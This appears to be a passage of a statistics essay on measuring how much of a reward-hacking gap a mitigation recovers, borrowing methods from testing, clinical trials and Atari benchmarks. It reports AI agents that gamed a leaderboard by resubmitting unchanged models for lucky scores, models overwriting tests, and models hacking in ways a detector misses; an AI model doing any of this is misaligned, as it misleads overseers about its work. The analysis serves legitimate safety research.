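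On a test with three problems of difficulty −2, 0 and 2, a student with an ability of 0 has an expected score of 50%. At abilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the expected scores are about 65%, 79%, 89%, 95% and 98%. The first unit of ability adds 15 points and the last adds only 3. If the unmitigated, mitigated and loophole-free models have abilities of 3, 4 and 5, R is 0.5 when calculated from abilities but 0.68 when calculated from expected scores.

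These estimates depend on the Rasch model's strong assumptions that a single ability explains all the results, that answers are otherwise independent, and that the problems have the same relative difficulty for everyone. Reward hacking could easily violate the last assumption. A model that solves easy problems but overwrites the tests on hard ones will do worse on the hard problems than its results on the easy ones predict. Researchers can check for this by comparing predicted and actual solve rates separately for easy and hard problems. They also need enough answers to estimate the difficulties. If every model solves every problem, they can't use an item response model to determine which is the most capable.

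Ho and Reardon use only the order of the scores, so they don't have to choose a scale. One of their measures is the probability that a randomly chosen student from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen student from another. Stretching the scale doesn't change this probability. But the measure is of little use for comparing a few training runs, because it reaches 100% as soon as every mitigated run beats every unmitigated one, whether by 1 point or by 50.

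For task performance, percentages are the best default because they show the share of problems solved. If the loophole-free model solves more than about 90%, R is worth calculating in log-odds as well. A large difference between the two values of R means the conclusion depends on the scale, and a test with harder problems would be more informative than either value. Reporting two measures side by side is common in physics education. For example, *Improving student understanding of quantum measurement in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space* (2025) gives both normalized gain and Cohen's d for each question.

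### Clipping values below 0 or above 1

Clipping replaces every R below 0 with 0 and every R above 1 with 1. R can fall outside that range because its limits come from the solve rates, which must lie between 0% and 100%. In Task A, R can range from −1.5, if the mitigated model solves nothing, to 11, if it solves everything.

The test can still measure improvement above the loophole-free result of 20%, because many problems remain unsolved. Clipping the normalized score at 1 would create an artificial ceiling, much like the ones Koedel and Betts imposed on purpose.

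Counting negative estimates of R as 0 biases their average upward, just as capping estimates at 1 biases it downward. Suppose a mitigation has no effect and the estimates have a standard error of 0.2. Over many repetitions, they average about 0 without clipping. If the negative ones count as 0, the average is 0.08, so the mitigation seems to help slightly. For a mitigation that fully matches the loophole-free run, clipping at 1 lowers the average from 1 to 0.92. With a standard error of 0.4, both biases double. Clipping also reduces the standard deviation of the estimates by about 40% in these examples, so the biased averages look more precise than the unclipped ones.

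Researchers can still limit the axis of a plot so that one extreme value doesn't compress the rest, as long as they label that value with its actual size. If many values are far outside the range from 0 to 1, the gap between the baselines is probably too small, and clipping the values would hide the problem.

Leaving out bad results can have a similar effect. Nissen and colleagues removed 43 final test scores because the students had apparently unlearned an implausible amount. They disclosed this but suspect that other studies may have dropped large negative gains without saying so. McKagan and colleagues mention that up to half of the students at some community colleges drop out of a course, which makes the course look more effective if the weakest students leave. The equivalent in a mitigation experiment is leaving out training runs that collapse. Dropping collapsed mitigated runs raises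 M and therefore R, while dropping collapsed unmitigated runs raises U and, if M is below L, lowers R.

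## What clinical trials learned from percentage improvement

Normalized gain divides a student's improvement by the distance to the top of a scale. Doctors more often divide a patient's improvement by the distance to the bottom, and report that symptoms fell by, say, 40%. Medical researchers have found several problems with such percentages, starting with disagreement over where the bottom of the scale is.

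### A scale that starts at 30

The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) measures the severity of schizophrenia. After an interview of about 45 minutes, a trained rater scores each of 30 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme) and adds up the scores. A patient with no symptoms therefore scores 30 instead of 0, and the maximum is 210.

On a scale whose lowest score is 30, a patient whose score falls from 90 to 60 has lost half of the 60 points that represented symptoms: (90 − 60) / (90 − 30) = 50%. Dividing the improvement by the starting score instead gives 30/90, or 33%. The error is larger for milder cases. A patient who goes from 50 to 30 has lost every symptom the scale measures, but the uncorrected improvement is only 40%.

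The corrected percentage has the same form as R, with the starting score as U, the later score as M, and 30 as L. A drop from 90 to 60 therefore gives (60 − 90) / (30 − 90) = 0.5. The uncorrected version sets L to 0, a score no patient can reach.

Many trials count patients as "responders" if their scores fall by at least a certain percentage, often 50%. Without the correction, nobody who starts at 59 or lower can meet the 50% threshold, because half of 59 is less than 30, the lowest possible score.

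*The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale for Schizophrenia* (Obermeier and colleagues, 2012) uses simulations to test whether this error could change a trial's conclusion. Each simulated trial had two groups of 500 patients, with scores based on those of 400 real patients, and the groups were compared with and without the correction. The table shows how many of 100 simulated trials gave a significant difference by one calculation but not by the other.

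| Average starting score | True difference between groups | Average percentage change | Responders, 20% cutoff | Responders, 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 62.5 | No | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| About 72.5 | No | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| About 62.5 | Yes | 40 | 28 | 51 |
| About 72.5 | Yes | 17 | 26 | 32 |

The choice of calculation mattered most when the groups truly differed and the patients started with mild symptoms, and it could either strengthen or weaken the evidence. In the third row, leaving out the correction strengthened the evidence for a difference in average percentage change (an average t value of −2.41 instead of −1.44) but weakened the evidence from the 50% cutoff, because only 5% of patients counted as responders instead of 38%. Readers of a paper with uncorrected figures usually can't tell which way the correction would change them.

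The mistake was common even in leading journals. In *Is the PANSS used correctly?* (2011), Obermeier, Schennach-Wolff and colleagues searched ten highly ranked psychiatric journals and found 39 papers that reported percentage changes on the scale. At least 24 of them (62%) had not subtracted the 30 points. Nine had, and the method in the other six remained unknown. Only two papers explained the correction, so for most of the rest, Obermeier and colleagues had to write to the researchers to ask what they had done.

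### A hack rate that cannot reach zero

The relative reduction in hacking has the same error when the detector flags some honest responses as hacks, because these false positives keep the measured hack rate above zero.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of hacks and 5% of honest responses. If the true hack rate is h, the measured rate is

0.9h + 0.05(1 − h) = 0.05 + 0.85h

A model that never hacks then has a measured hack rate of 5%. The true hack rate falls from 80% to 10% on Task A and from 6% to 1% on Task B. Applying this detector to these two invented tasks gives the following results.

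| Invented task | Measured U | Measured L | Measured M | True relative reduction | Measured relative reduction | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 73% | 5% | 13.5% | 87.5% | 82% | 0.875 |
| Task B | 10.1% | 5% | 5.85% | 83% | 42% | 0.83 |

The false positives hardly affect the result in Task A, but in Task B they halve the mitigation's apparent effect. Even a mitigation that stopped all hacking in Task B would show a reduction of only about 50%. Task B resembles the patient who starts at 50 points, because much of the measured hacking consists of false positives, in the same way that much of the patient's score is the minimum of the scale.

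R equals the true relative reduction in both tasks, because the detector's errors shift and rescale all the measured rates in the same way, and this cancels out in R. This holds only if the detector has the same error rates on all three models, which is doubtful for some mitigations. A model that loses reward for flagged responses may learn to hack in ways the detector misses. If the detector caught only 45% of the mitigated model's hacks in Task A, the measured M would be 9% and R would rise to 0.94, even though the model hacked as often as before. Researchers can check for this by reading a sample of unflagged responses from each model.

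The design of the PANSS scale sets its minimum score, but a detector's false positive rate has to be measured. A loophole-free run measures it on honest code from the model and task being studied. Using the rate from the detector's original evaluation would be riskier, since the detector may flag honest code from a different model or task more or less often.

### Four ways to analyze the same trial

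Even a correctly calculated percentage can be a poor basis for a statistical test. Vickers (2001), in *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome*, simulated a randomized trial that measures every patient before and after treatment. He compared four analyses by their power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that really exists:

- comparing the two groups' final scores
- comparing their changes in score
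- comparing their percentage changes
- analysis of covariance, which compares final scores after adjusting for the starting scores

The power depends on how strongly patients' starting scores correlate with their final scores, so Vickers repeated the simulation for five correlations.

| Analysis | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
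| Change in score | 50.7% | 59.2% | about 70% | 84.8% | 97.7% |
| Percentage change | 45.1% | 56.4% | 67.0% | 82.7% | 97.1% |
| Analysis of covariance | 72.3% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 90.8% | 98.6% |

Analysis of covariance had the highest power at every correlation, and percentage change always had less power than the simple change in score. At a correlation of 0.5, percentage change would miss a real effect in 33% of trials, compared with about 18% for analysis of covariance. The 70.5% power for final scores is roughly that of a trial with 50 patients per group in which the treatment improves scores by half a standard deviation.

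A short calculation explains most of the table. Let ρ be the correlation, and suppose that starting and final scores have the same variance, σ². The variance that remains in each analysis is then

- σ² for final scores
- 2(1 − ρ)σ² for changes in score
- (1 − ρ²)σ² for analysis of covariance

Subtracting the starting score removes lasting differences between patients but adds the random error in the starting score. These effects cancel when starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.5, so final scores and changes have the same variance and statistical power. At that correlation, analysis of covariance reduces the variance by a quarter, so it needs about a quarter fewer patients. Percentage change also divides by the starting score, which introduces its random error again.

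Dividing separately for each patient can make a result useless. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (2021) reports on people who had given up statins, a group of cholesterol-lowering drugs, because of side effects. During the trial they took statins in some periods, a placebo in others, and no tablets in the rest. The researchers wanted to know how much of the statin's side effects the placebo also caused, which is a ratio of the same form as R:

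(symptoms on placebo − symptoms without tablets) / (symptoms on statin − symptoms without tablets)

The researchers planned to calculate this ratio for each patient and average the results, assuming that it would always be between 0 and 1. But some patients had fewer symptoms on statins than without tablets, which made their denominators negative. The average was 2.2, with a 95% interval from −62.3 to 66.7. On statistical advice, the researchers pooled the symptom scores before dividing and got 0.90. They published both figures and explained why they had abandoned their original plan.

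### How analysis of covariance works

Analysis of covariance fits an equation to all the patients in a trial. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, write it as

final score = a + b × starting score + c × group

where "group" is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The treatment effect is c, the difference in final scores between treated and untreated patients who started at the same level. Moving the starting score to the left-hand side gives

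final score − b × starting score = a + c × group

Setting b to 0 amounts to comparing final scores, and setting it to 1 amounts to comparing changes. Analysis of covariance instead estimates b from the data.

The adjustment also corrects for groups that differ by chance at the start. Clifton and Clifton give the example of an acupuncture trial in which higher scores are better and the treatment does nothing. If the treated group happens to start with lower scores, it will probably also finish somewhat lower, so comparing final scores makes acupuncture look harmful. But unusually low scores tend to rise when they are measured again, because they were partly due to bad luck. Because of this regression to the mean, comparing changes in scores makes acupuncture look helpful.

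For reward hacking, the tasks can take the place of the patients, with each task's unmitigated hack rate as the starting score and its mitigated hack rate as the final score. Suppose a team has 20 tasks but can afford only one mitigated condition for each. It randomly assigns ten tasks to mitigation X and ten to mitigation Y, with these average results:

| Mitigation | Unmitigated hack rate | Mitigated hack rate | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
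|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 20% | 30 | 60% |
| Y | 60% | 24% | 36 | 60% |

X has the lower final hack rate, Y has the larger reduction in points, and their relative reductions are equal. Suppose that within each group of tasks, each additional point of unmitigated hacking is associated with b = 0.3 more points after mitigation. Y's tasks started 10 points higher, which accounts for 3 of the 4 points between the final hack rates. After adjustment, X is better by 1 point, a difference that could easily be due to chance with ten tasks each.

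The team doesn't need this adjustment to compare mitigations X and Y if it can test both on every task. Each task's unmitigated hack rate is then the same for X and Y, so it cancels when the team subtracts one mitigated result from the other. There is also nothing to adjust for when all runs on a single task start from the same model, as they usually do in reward hacking experiments.

The same kind of equation can test an assumption behind R. Rearranging the formula for R gives

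M = R × L + (1 − R) × U

If a mitigation recovers the same fraction on every task, the mitigated results will follow this equation with a single value of R. Researchers with many tasks can fit M = a + b × U + d × L and check whether a is close to 0 and b + d is close to 1. If either condition fails, no single R describes the mitigation well. Random error in U pulls b toward zero, which makes the mitigation look more effective on the worst tasks than it is. Averaging several unmitigated runs per task reduces this bias.

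Clifton and Clifton's advice on analysis of covariance covers only continuous outcomes, not runs that researchers record only as hacking or not hacking. Hack rates are continuous enough, but a straight line fits them poorly near 0% and 100%. The adjustment also works best when tasks are randomly assigned to mitigations. *Response Time Dynamics From Noncognitive Ordinal Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2026), a study of depression in older people, used simple changes in score partly because the adjusted estimate can be biased if starting severity is related to the treatment. The same could happen when comparing mitigations from different papers, if one team chose tasks with much more hacking than the other team did.

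### Responders in bands of 25%

An average improvement of 40% could mean that every patient improved by 40%, or that some recovered completely while others didn't improve at all. Counting responders, the patients whose improvement reaches a chosen cutoff, distinguishes these cases, but the count depends on the cutoff. Trials of schizophrenia drugs have used cutoffs of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.

*Defining 'response' in antipsychotic drug trials* (Leucht, Davis and colleagues, 2007) reanalyzed seven trials with 1,870 patients using different cutoffs for response. The p-values and the differences in response rates between drugs varied substantially with the cutoff, while the ratios of response rates varied less. Low cutoffs were not better at detecting differences between drugs, contrary to what many researchers had believed.

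Leucht and colleagues recommend choosing the main cutoff before the trial, for clinical reasons, and publishing a table of responders in steps of 25% improvement, up to a complete loss of symptoms. A similar table can show how the recovered fraction varies across tasks. In this invented example, researchers tested two mitigations on the same 12 tasks.

| R on the task | Steady mitigation | Uneven mitigation |
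|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0 tasks | 4 tasks |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 tasks | 0 tasks |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 12 tasks | 0 tasks |
| Above 0.75 | 0 tasks | 8 tasks |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the steady mitigation succeeds on all 12 tasks and the uneven one on 8. With a cutoff of 0.75, the steady mitigation succeeds on none and the uneven one still on 8. A paper that reported only one of these counts could make either mitigation look better, depending on the cutoff it chose. Readers can also see from the full table which four tasks the uneven mitigation failed on, and these may share a type of loophole.

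Such a table needs fairly precise values of R. If the standard error is 0.2, the estimate for a task with a true R of 0.5 will fall below 0.25 or above 0.75 about one time in five. Bands are also a poor substitute for the original values in a statistical test, since they treat an R of 0.51 and an R of 0.74 as equal.

### Finding out which changes matter

A 50% cutoff is only a convention unless someone has checked what it means for patients. Psychiatrists have checked this by comparing the PANSS with the Clinical Global Impression scale, on which a clinician rates a patient's overall improvement from 1 (very much improved) to 7 (very much worse).

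The usual method, equipercentile linking, matches values on the two scales that have the same rank among the patients. If clinicians rate 30% of patients as "much improved" or better, the matching PANSS reduction is the one that 30% of patients reach or exceed. Unlike regression, it doesn't treat one scale as the cause or predictor of the other.

Obermeier describes three such analyses, one of which he worked on. In all of them, a PANSS reduction of about 50% corresponded to "much improved". A reduction of 20%, which some trials had counted as a response, corresponded only to "minimally improved". He suspects that cutoffs as low as 20% or 30% became common partly because researchers forgot to subtract the 30 points, which made improvements look smaller than they were.

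The link between PANSS scores and overall impressions of a patient can depend on which patients are studied. Obermeier and his colleagues studied patients in ordinary hospital treatment, while the earlier analyses used data from drug trials. The results for improvement were similar, but those for current severity were very different, so the same PANSS score did not mean that patients seemed equally ill. A smaller improvement can be valuable when a disease is hard to treat. According to Obermeier, one proposal sets the cutoff at 50% for acutely ill patients and at 25% for patients whom earlier treatments have not helped.

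Developers could link hack rates to practical judgments in a similar way. Engineers could use several models without knowing how each was trained, and rate how much extra checking each model's code required. The developers could then find the hack rate below which the engineers noticed no difference from the loophole-free model. That rate would probably vary with the work, since a hack in a throwaway script does less harm than one in a payment system.

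### Keeping a share of an established drug's benefit

If an effective treatment exists for a deadly disease, it is unethical to give some patients a placebo. Companies therefore compare a new drug with the established one in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that the new drug is not much worse.

To define "not much worse", regulators often require the new drug to preserve a certain share of the established drug's advantage over placebo. If T, C and P are the results for the new drug, the established drug and placebo, the preserved fraction is

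(T − P) / (C − P)

This is the same ratio as R, with P in place of U and C in place of L. Requiring the fraction to exceed q is the same as requiring

C − T < (1 − q)(C − P)

The right-hand side is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of benefit the regulator will accept. If the established drug cures 40% of patients and a placebo cures 30%, the new drug must cure more than 35% to preserve half of the benefit.

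The trial has no placebo group, so C − P has to be estimated from earlier trials and is uncertain. Current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), describes two ways to deal with this uncertainty.

**The fixed-margin method** replaces the estimated benefit with the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. The FDA used it for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the established drug, streptokinase, had lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, and the lower end of the interval was 2.1 points. The FDA wanted reteplase to preserve at least half of the benefit, so the margin, the largest acceptable increase in mortality over streptokinase, was 1.05 points. The new trial ruled out a larger increase, and reteplase was approved. Using the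 estimate of 2.6 points would have given a more lenient margin of 1.3 points.

**The synthesis method** sets no margin in advance. It combines the new trial with the earlier ones and tests whether

(T − C) + (1 − q)(C − P)

is above zero. Collecting the terms gives T − qC − (1 − q)P, the same expression that Fieller's method tests for each candidate ratio.

The two methods imply different standard errors for the comparison of the new drug with placebo. If s₁ is the standard error from the earlier trials and s₂ the one from the new trial, the synthesis method uses √(s₁² + s₂²). The fixed-margin method is equivalent to using s₁ + s₂, which is always larger. The FDA regards the difference as an allowance for the possibility that the established drug works less well now than in the earlier trials, for instance because other care has improved.

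The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) illustrates both methods with one example. An established drug is 13 points better than placebo, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16. To preserve 60% of the benefit, the fixed-margin method sets the margin at 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. In the new trial, the new drug does 5 points better than the established one, with an interval from −1 to 11. It passes because the interval excludes a loss of 4 points. The synthesis method estimates 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2 points, with an interval from about 4.1 to 16.3. The drug passes this test too, because the whole interval is above zero.

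The draft calls a trial with all three groups the best design scientifically, though often hard to justify ethically. Reward hacking experiments involve no patients, so researchers can train all three kinds of model and use Fieller's method. The regulators' methods are useful when training a new unmitigated baseline would cost too much. Suppose a team takes the performance gap in Task A from earlier runs, where it was 8 points with a standard error of 1.4, giving a lower limit of 5.2. To claim that a new mitigation recovers at least half of the gap, the team would have to rule out a shortfall of more than 2.6 points from a newly trained loophole-free model. The claim also assumes that the loophole would do as much damage in the new setup as in the old one, and small changes in the prompt or the length of training can make that assumption false.

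The size of an established drug's benefit may be more stable as a ratio than as a difference. The FDA gives an example in which a drug always prevents a quarter of bad outcomes. Where 80% of untreated patients have a bad outcome, it helps 20 of every 100 patients, but where only 20% do, it helps 5. If a trial in the second group used a margin of 20 points from the first, even a useless drug could meet it. As heart attack care improved and fewer patients died, the agency switched to ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs. Anyone who borrows a baseline gap for hack rates faces the same choice, and should check on several tasks whether the reduction in points or the relative reduction varies less.

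### How large a share is enough

Statistics can't determine how much of an existing drug's benefit a new drug should preserve. In trials of heart drugs, the FDA usually requires half. It acknowledges that this choice is partly practical, because a stricter requirement would often make the trial too large to carry out. It may still accept a trial that rules out a loss of 52% of the benefit instead of the planned 50%, but a trial that can't rule out the loss of the entire benefit normally fails.

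EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to this requirement when the FDA published a draft in 2010. It called the choice of a fraction subjective and probably often poorly understood, and proposed that showing some benefit over placebo should be enough, as it is in placebo-controlled trials. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA did not redefine the margin in the final version. The agency argues that patients with a serious disease would be giving up a treatment known to work, so a new drug that kept very little of its benefit would harm them.

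The European Medicines Agency accepts a preserved fraction as statistical protection against errors in the assumed benefit, but not as sufficient reason to call a loss acceptable. If the established drug has a very large effect, losing even a small share of it may be too great a loss for patients. The agency's draft therefore asks companies to justify the margin by what the loss would mean for patients.

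Requiring a minimum R has the same weakness. Suppose a developer can tolerate a hack rate at most 5 percentage points above that of the loophole-free model. In Task A, where the gap is 80 points, the mitigation needs an R of at least 0.94, so its actual R of 0.875 is too low. In Task B, where the gap is only 6 points, an R of 0.17 would be enough.

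## Combining scores across tasks and outcomes

Researchers usually test a mitigation on several tasks and want one figure for all of them. The choice of average can change that figure more than a real difference between two mitigations would.

### When the narrowest gap decides the average

In a third invented example, Task C, the loophole barely lowers the solve rate. The unmitigated model solves 19% of the problems, the loophole-free model 20% and the mitigated model 22%.

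| Invented task | U | L | M | M − U | L − U | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 12% | 20% | 17% | 5 | 8 | 0.625 |
| Task B | 17% | 20% | 19% | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Task C | 19% | 20% | 22% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | | | | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |

On two of the three tasks, the mitigation recovered only about two thirds of the gap, yet the mean of the three fractions is 1.43, as if the mitigation worked much better than repairing the tasks. The median is 0.67, and dividing the summed effects by the summed gaps gives 10/12 = 0.83.

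The mean depends almost entirely on Task C, where the gap is least certain. If the loophole-free model had solved 19.5% of Task C instead of 20%, R on that task would be 6 and the mean 2.43. At 18.5%, R would be −6 and the mean −1.57. The ratio of the sums would change little, to 0.87 at 19.5% and 0.95 at 18.5%.

The ratio of the sums, like an R calculated from average solve rates, gives more weight to tasks with wider gaps. Task A gets 8/12 of the weight, Task B 3/12 and Task C 1/12. The ratio is the share of the total damage across the three tasks that the mitigation prevented. Fieller's method works for it too. If every solve rate has a standard error of 1 point and the tasks are independent, the variances add, and the 95% interval is 0.49 to 1.31.

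When the gaps differ greatly, this weighting lets the task with the largest gap dominate the combined figure. For the hack rate, the gap is 80 points in Task A and 6 in Task B, so Task A determines 93% of the combined figure. A mitigation could fail completely on Task B and still recover 0.81 overall. Researchers who want every task to count equally have to average the per-task fractions instead, after removing tasks whose gap is too narrow. Task C would be removed, because its gap is only 0.7 standard errors.

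Something like Task C may have occurred in *EnsemW2S* (2025), a study of weak-to-strong supervision. When GPT-2-medium supervised GPT-2-large, the student recovered more than 100% of the performance gap. The two models are neighboring sizes from one family, so the gap between them was probably small, and a gain of a few points could have pushed recovery above 100%. *EnsemW2S* instead presents the result as evidence that a student can exceed its supposed ceiling.

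### Human-normalized scores in Atari games

Reinforcement learning researchers faced a similar problem when they began testing algorithms on dozens of Atari video games, whose scores have no common unit. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind put the scores on one scale:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

The human-normalized score is 0 for an agent that plays no better than random button presses and 1 for an agent that matches a human tester. It uses the same formula as R, with random play as U and human play as L.

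Researchers still use the original reference scores, for example in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The gap between the random and human scores varies enormously by game. Random play earns 0.1 points in Boxing and the human earned 12.1, while in Private Eye the two scores are 24.9 and 69,571.3. An agent with 60 points in Boxing therefore has a normalized score of about 5, and one with 5,000 points in Private Eye has about 0.07. A narrow gap like the one in Boxing can give one game a very large influence on the mean. It doesn't add random error the way a narrow gap between two trained models does, because researchers treat the reference scores as constants.

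Sources disagree on how skilled the human tester was. *Improving Weak World Models* calls the reference a professional's score, but *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls it a beginner's. On the usual scale, human world records for 58 games have a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. The Rainbow algorithm had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%, so it was "superhuman" by this measure but far below the best human players. The 2019 paper recommends using the world records as the ceiling.

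Researchers disagreed for years about whether to use the mean or the median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that researchers can raise an algorithm's median by tuning the algorithm for the few games near the middle of the ranking, while its mean stays poor. Some researchers instead capped each score at 1, which draws attention to the games where an agent is still worse than the human.

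### Averages that withstand outliers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues showed how unreliable these summaries are when researchers train only a few models. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows two to three hours of play per game. Then they repeatedly drew a few of these runs at random to see how much a typical paper's result depends on luck.

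Most earlier papers had used three to five runs, but the median needed 50 to 100 before its uncertainty became small. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five and 100 runs, over a third of the algorithm's 0.08 advantage over a competitor.

A single game could distort the mean. In a larger comparison of 55 games, two algorithms had normalized scores above 50 on James Bond. That game alone adds 0.9 to each algorithm's mean, almost as much as matching the human tester on every game would.

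Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. The following invented values of R, one for each of eight tasks, show how it differs from the other two averages.

| Values of R on eight tasks | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 6 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
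| −1, −1, −1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

In the second row, the mitigation does serious harm on three tasks. The median doesn't change, and the single value of 6 keeps the mean fairly high. Only the interquartile mean falls sharply, but it would miss harm confined to one or two of the eight tasks, so it can't replace a list of the individual results.

They also recommend reporting an interval with whichever average a paper uses. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, resamples the runs of each task separately and recalculates the average each time. Its intervals were reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. For R, the resampling has to include the runs of both baselines.

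A performance profile can show more than any average because it plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, that algorithm is better by any sensible average. In practice the curves often cross, and then the ranking depends on which average is used. Agarwal and colleagues found that well-known Atari algorithms ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean.

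Agarwal and colleagues advise against normalizing by another algorithm's results when doing so produces extreme values. Papers on Procgen, a set of 16 games, commonly reported scores relative to an algorithm called PPO, and a few games dominated the mean. They prefer to use the estimated minimum and maximum score of each game as endpoints. The equivalent for R would be to use a perfect score as the ceiling. This would make the average more stable, but R would no longer compare the mitigation with repairing the loophole.

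*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) plots a performance profile for 57 games and also estimates the median from only three or ten of them. These estimates save computing time but assume that earlier relationships between the games still hold. Predicting a mitigation's result on many loopholes from its results on three would be riskier, since a new mitigation may fail on the loopholes that earlier ones handled well.

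### Ten alignment failures and a geometric mean

In their August 2026 study of automated alignment research, Chen and colleagues had the opposite worry about averages. They wanted to prevent AI agents from earning a high score by fixing one easy benchmark and neglecting the others.

For each of the ten kinds of misbehavior, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method, and train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then returned a score for each benchmark, called the closed fraction, which measures progress toward a perfect score. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

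The agents' goal was to maximize the geometric mean of the closed fractions. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 it is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01)^(1/3) = 0.20

compared with an ordinary mean of 0.60. Raising the weakest fraction from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.05 to the geometric mean, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to a perfect 1 adds less than 0.01. The agents therefore had a strong incentive to work on the weakest benchmark. If any fraction was zero or negative, the whole score was zero.

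| Alignment failure | Behavior | Gap to a perfect score closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the content | 60% |
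| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The 96% for reward hacking comes from one model with two billion parameters, Qwen3.5-2B, on benchmarks that test whether a model will pursue a known reward at the user's expense or tamper with a scoring rubric. This doesn't mean that the problem is nearly solved. None of the models trained on a task with an open loophole, so the result doesn't show whether the method would keep a model from learning to exploit one.

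The 26% score for sycophancy is low partly because it is a geometric mean. The best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third. The ordinary mean would be about 36%. The table also doesn't show that sycophancy is harder to fix than reward hacking, because the two rows use different benchmarks and a single difficult one can pull down the score.

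A geometric mean is sensitive to noise for the same reason. If random error changed the weakest fraction in the example from 0.01 to 0.03, the score would rise from 0.20 to 0.29. The geometric mean is also zero for any mitigation that does harm on one task, whether the harm is slight or great. This makes it more useful as a target for an automated search than as a summary for readers.

Chen and colleagues found that taking the geometric mean of all the scores didn't work when they had agents address ten kinds of misbehavior together. The untrained model already behaved well on most of them, which left little room for improvement, and a single score with no improvement would have made the mean zero. They therefore took the geometric mean of only the scores that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved.

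This version also has a flaw, because a slight improvement in one value can lower the score. If nine values are 0.5 and the tenth is 0, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the tenth improves to 0.01, the share rises from 0.9 to 1, but the geometric mean now includes a very small number, and the score falls to 0.34.

### The best of 150 attempts

Each percentage in the table is for the best of 44 to 221 proposed methods. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky methods. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 50% of a gap, and each measured score has a standard error of 4 points. The highest score will be about 60% on average, because the largest of 150 normally distributed values is about 2.6 standard errors above the mean.

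The bias shrinks but doesn't disappear when the methods really differ in quality, as they did in this study. Chen and colleagues warn about it when comparing the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The human figure comes from only a handful of ideas.

A summary can make the comparison look even more lopsided. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. The 85% is the average of the best results from several searches, while the 20% is the average of all six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. Repeating the search shows that it reliably finds high-scoring methods, but this doesn't remove the selection bias, because every search reports its highest score.

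Some agents exploited the noise. A monitoring model flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its kind of misbehavior, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a final result. Scoring a model again is good practice if researchers average all its scores, but the agents' leaderboard rewarded the highest one.

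Chen and colleagues checked the chosen methods on benchmarks the agents never saw, one for each kind of misbehavior. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks. For two kinds of misbehavior, they also audited methods from different parts of the ranking with Petri, a tool in which one AI model converses with another to provoke misbehavior and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10.

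| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower ratings indicate greater safety. Most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking, and the top-ranked methods were about as safe as average ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that small models and short training may limit what is possible, or that progress may continue too slowly to detect with so few methods. Luck in the ranking could also explain part of the pattern. Whatever the cause, a few more points at the top of such a leaderboard are weak evidence of a safer model.

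### What a high fraction promises elsewhere

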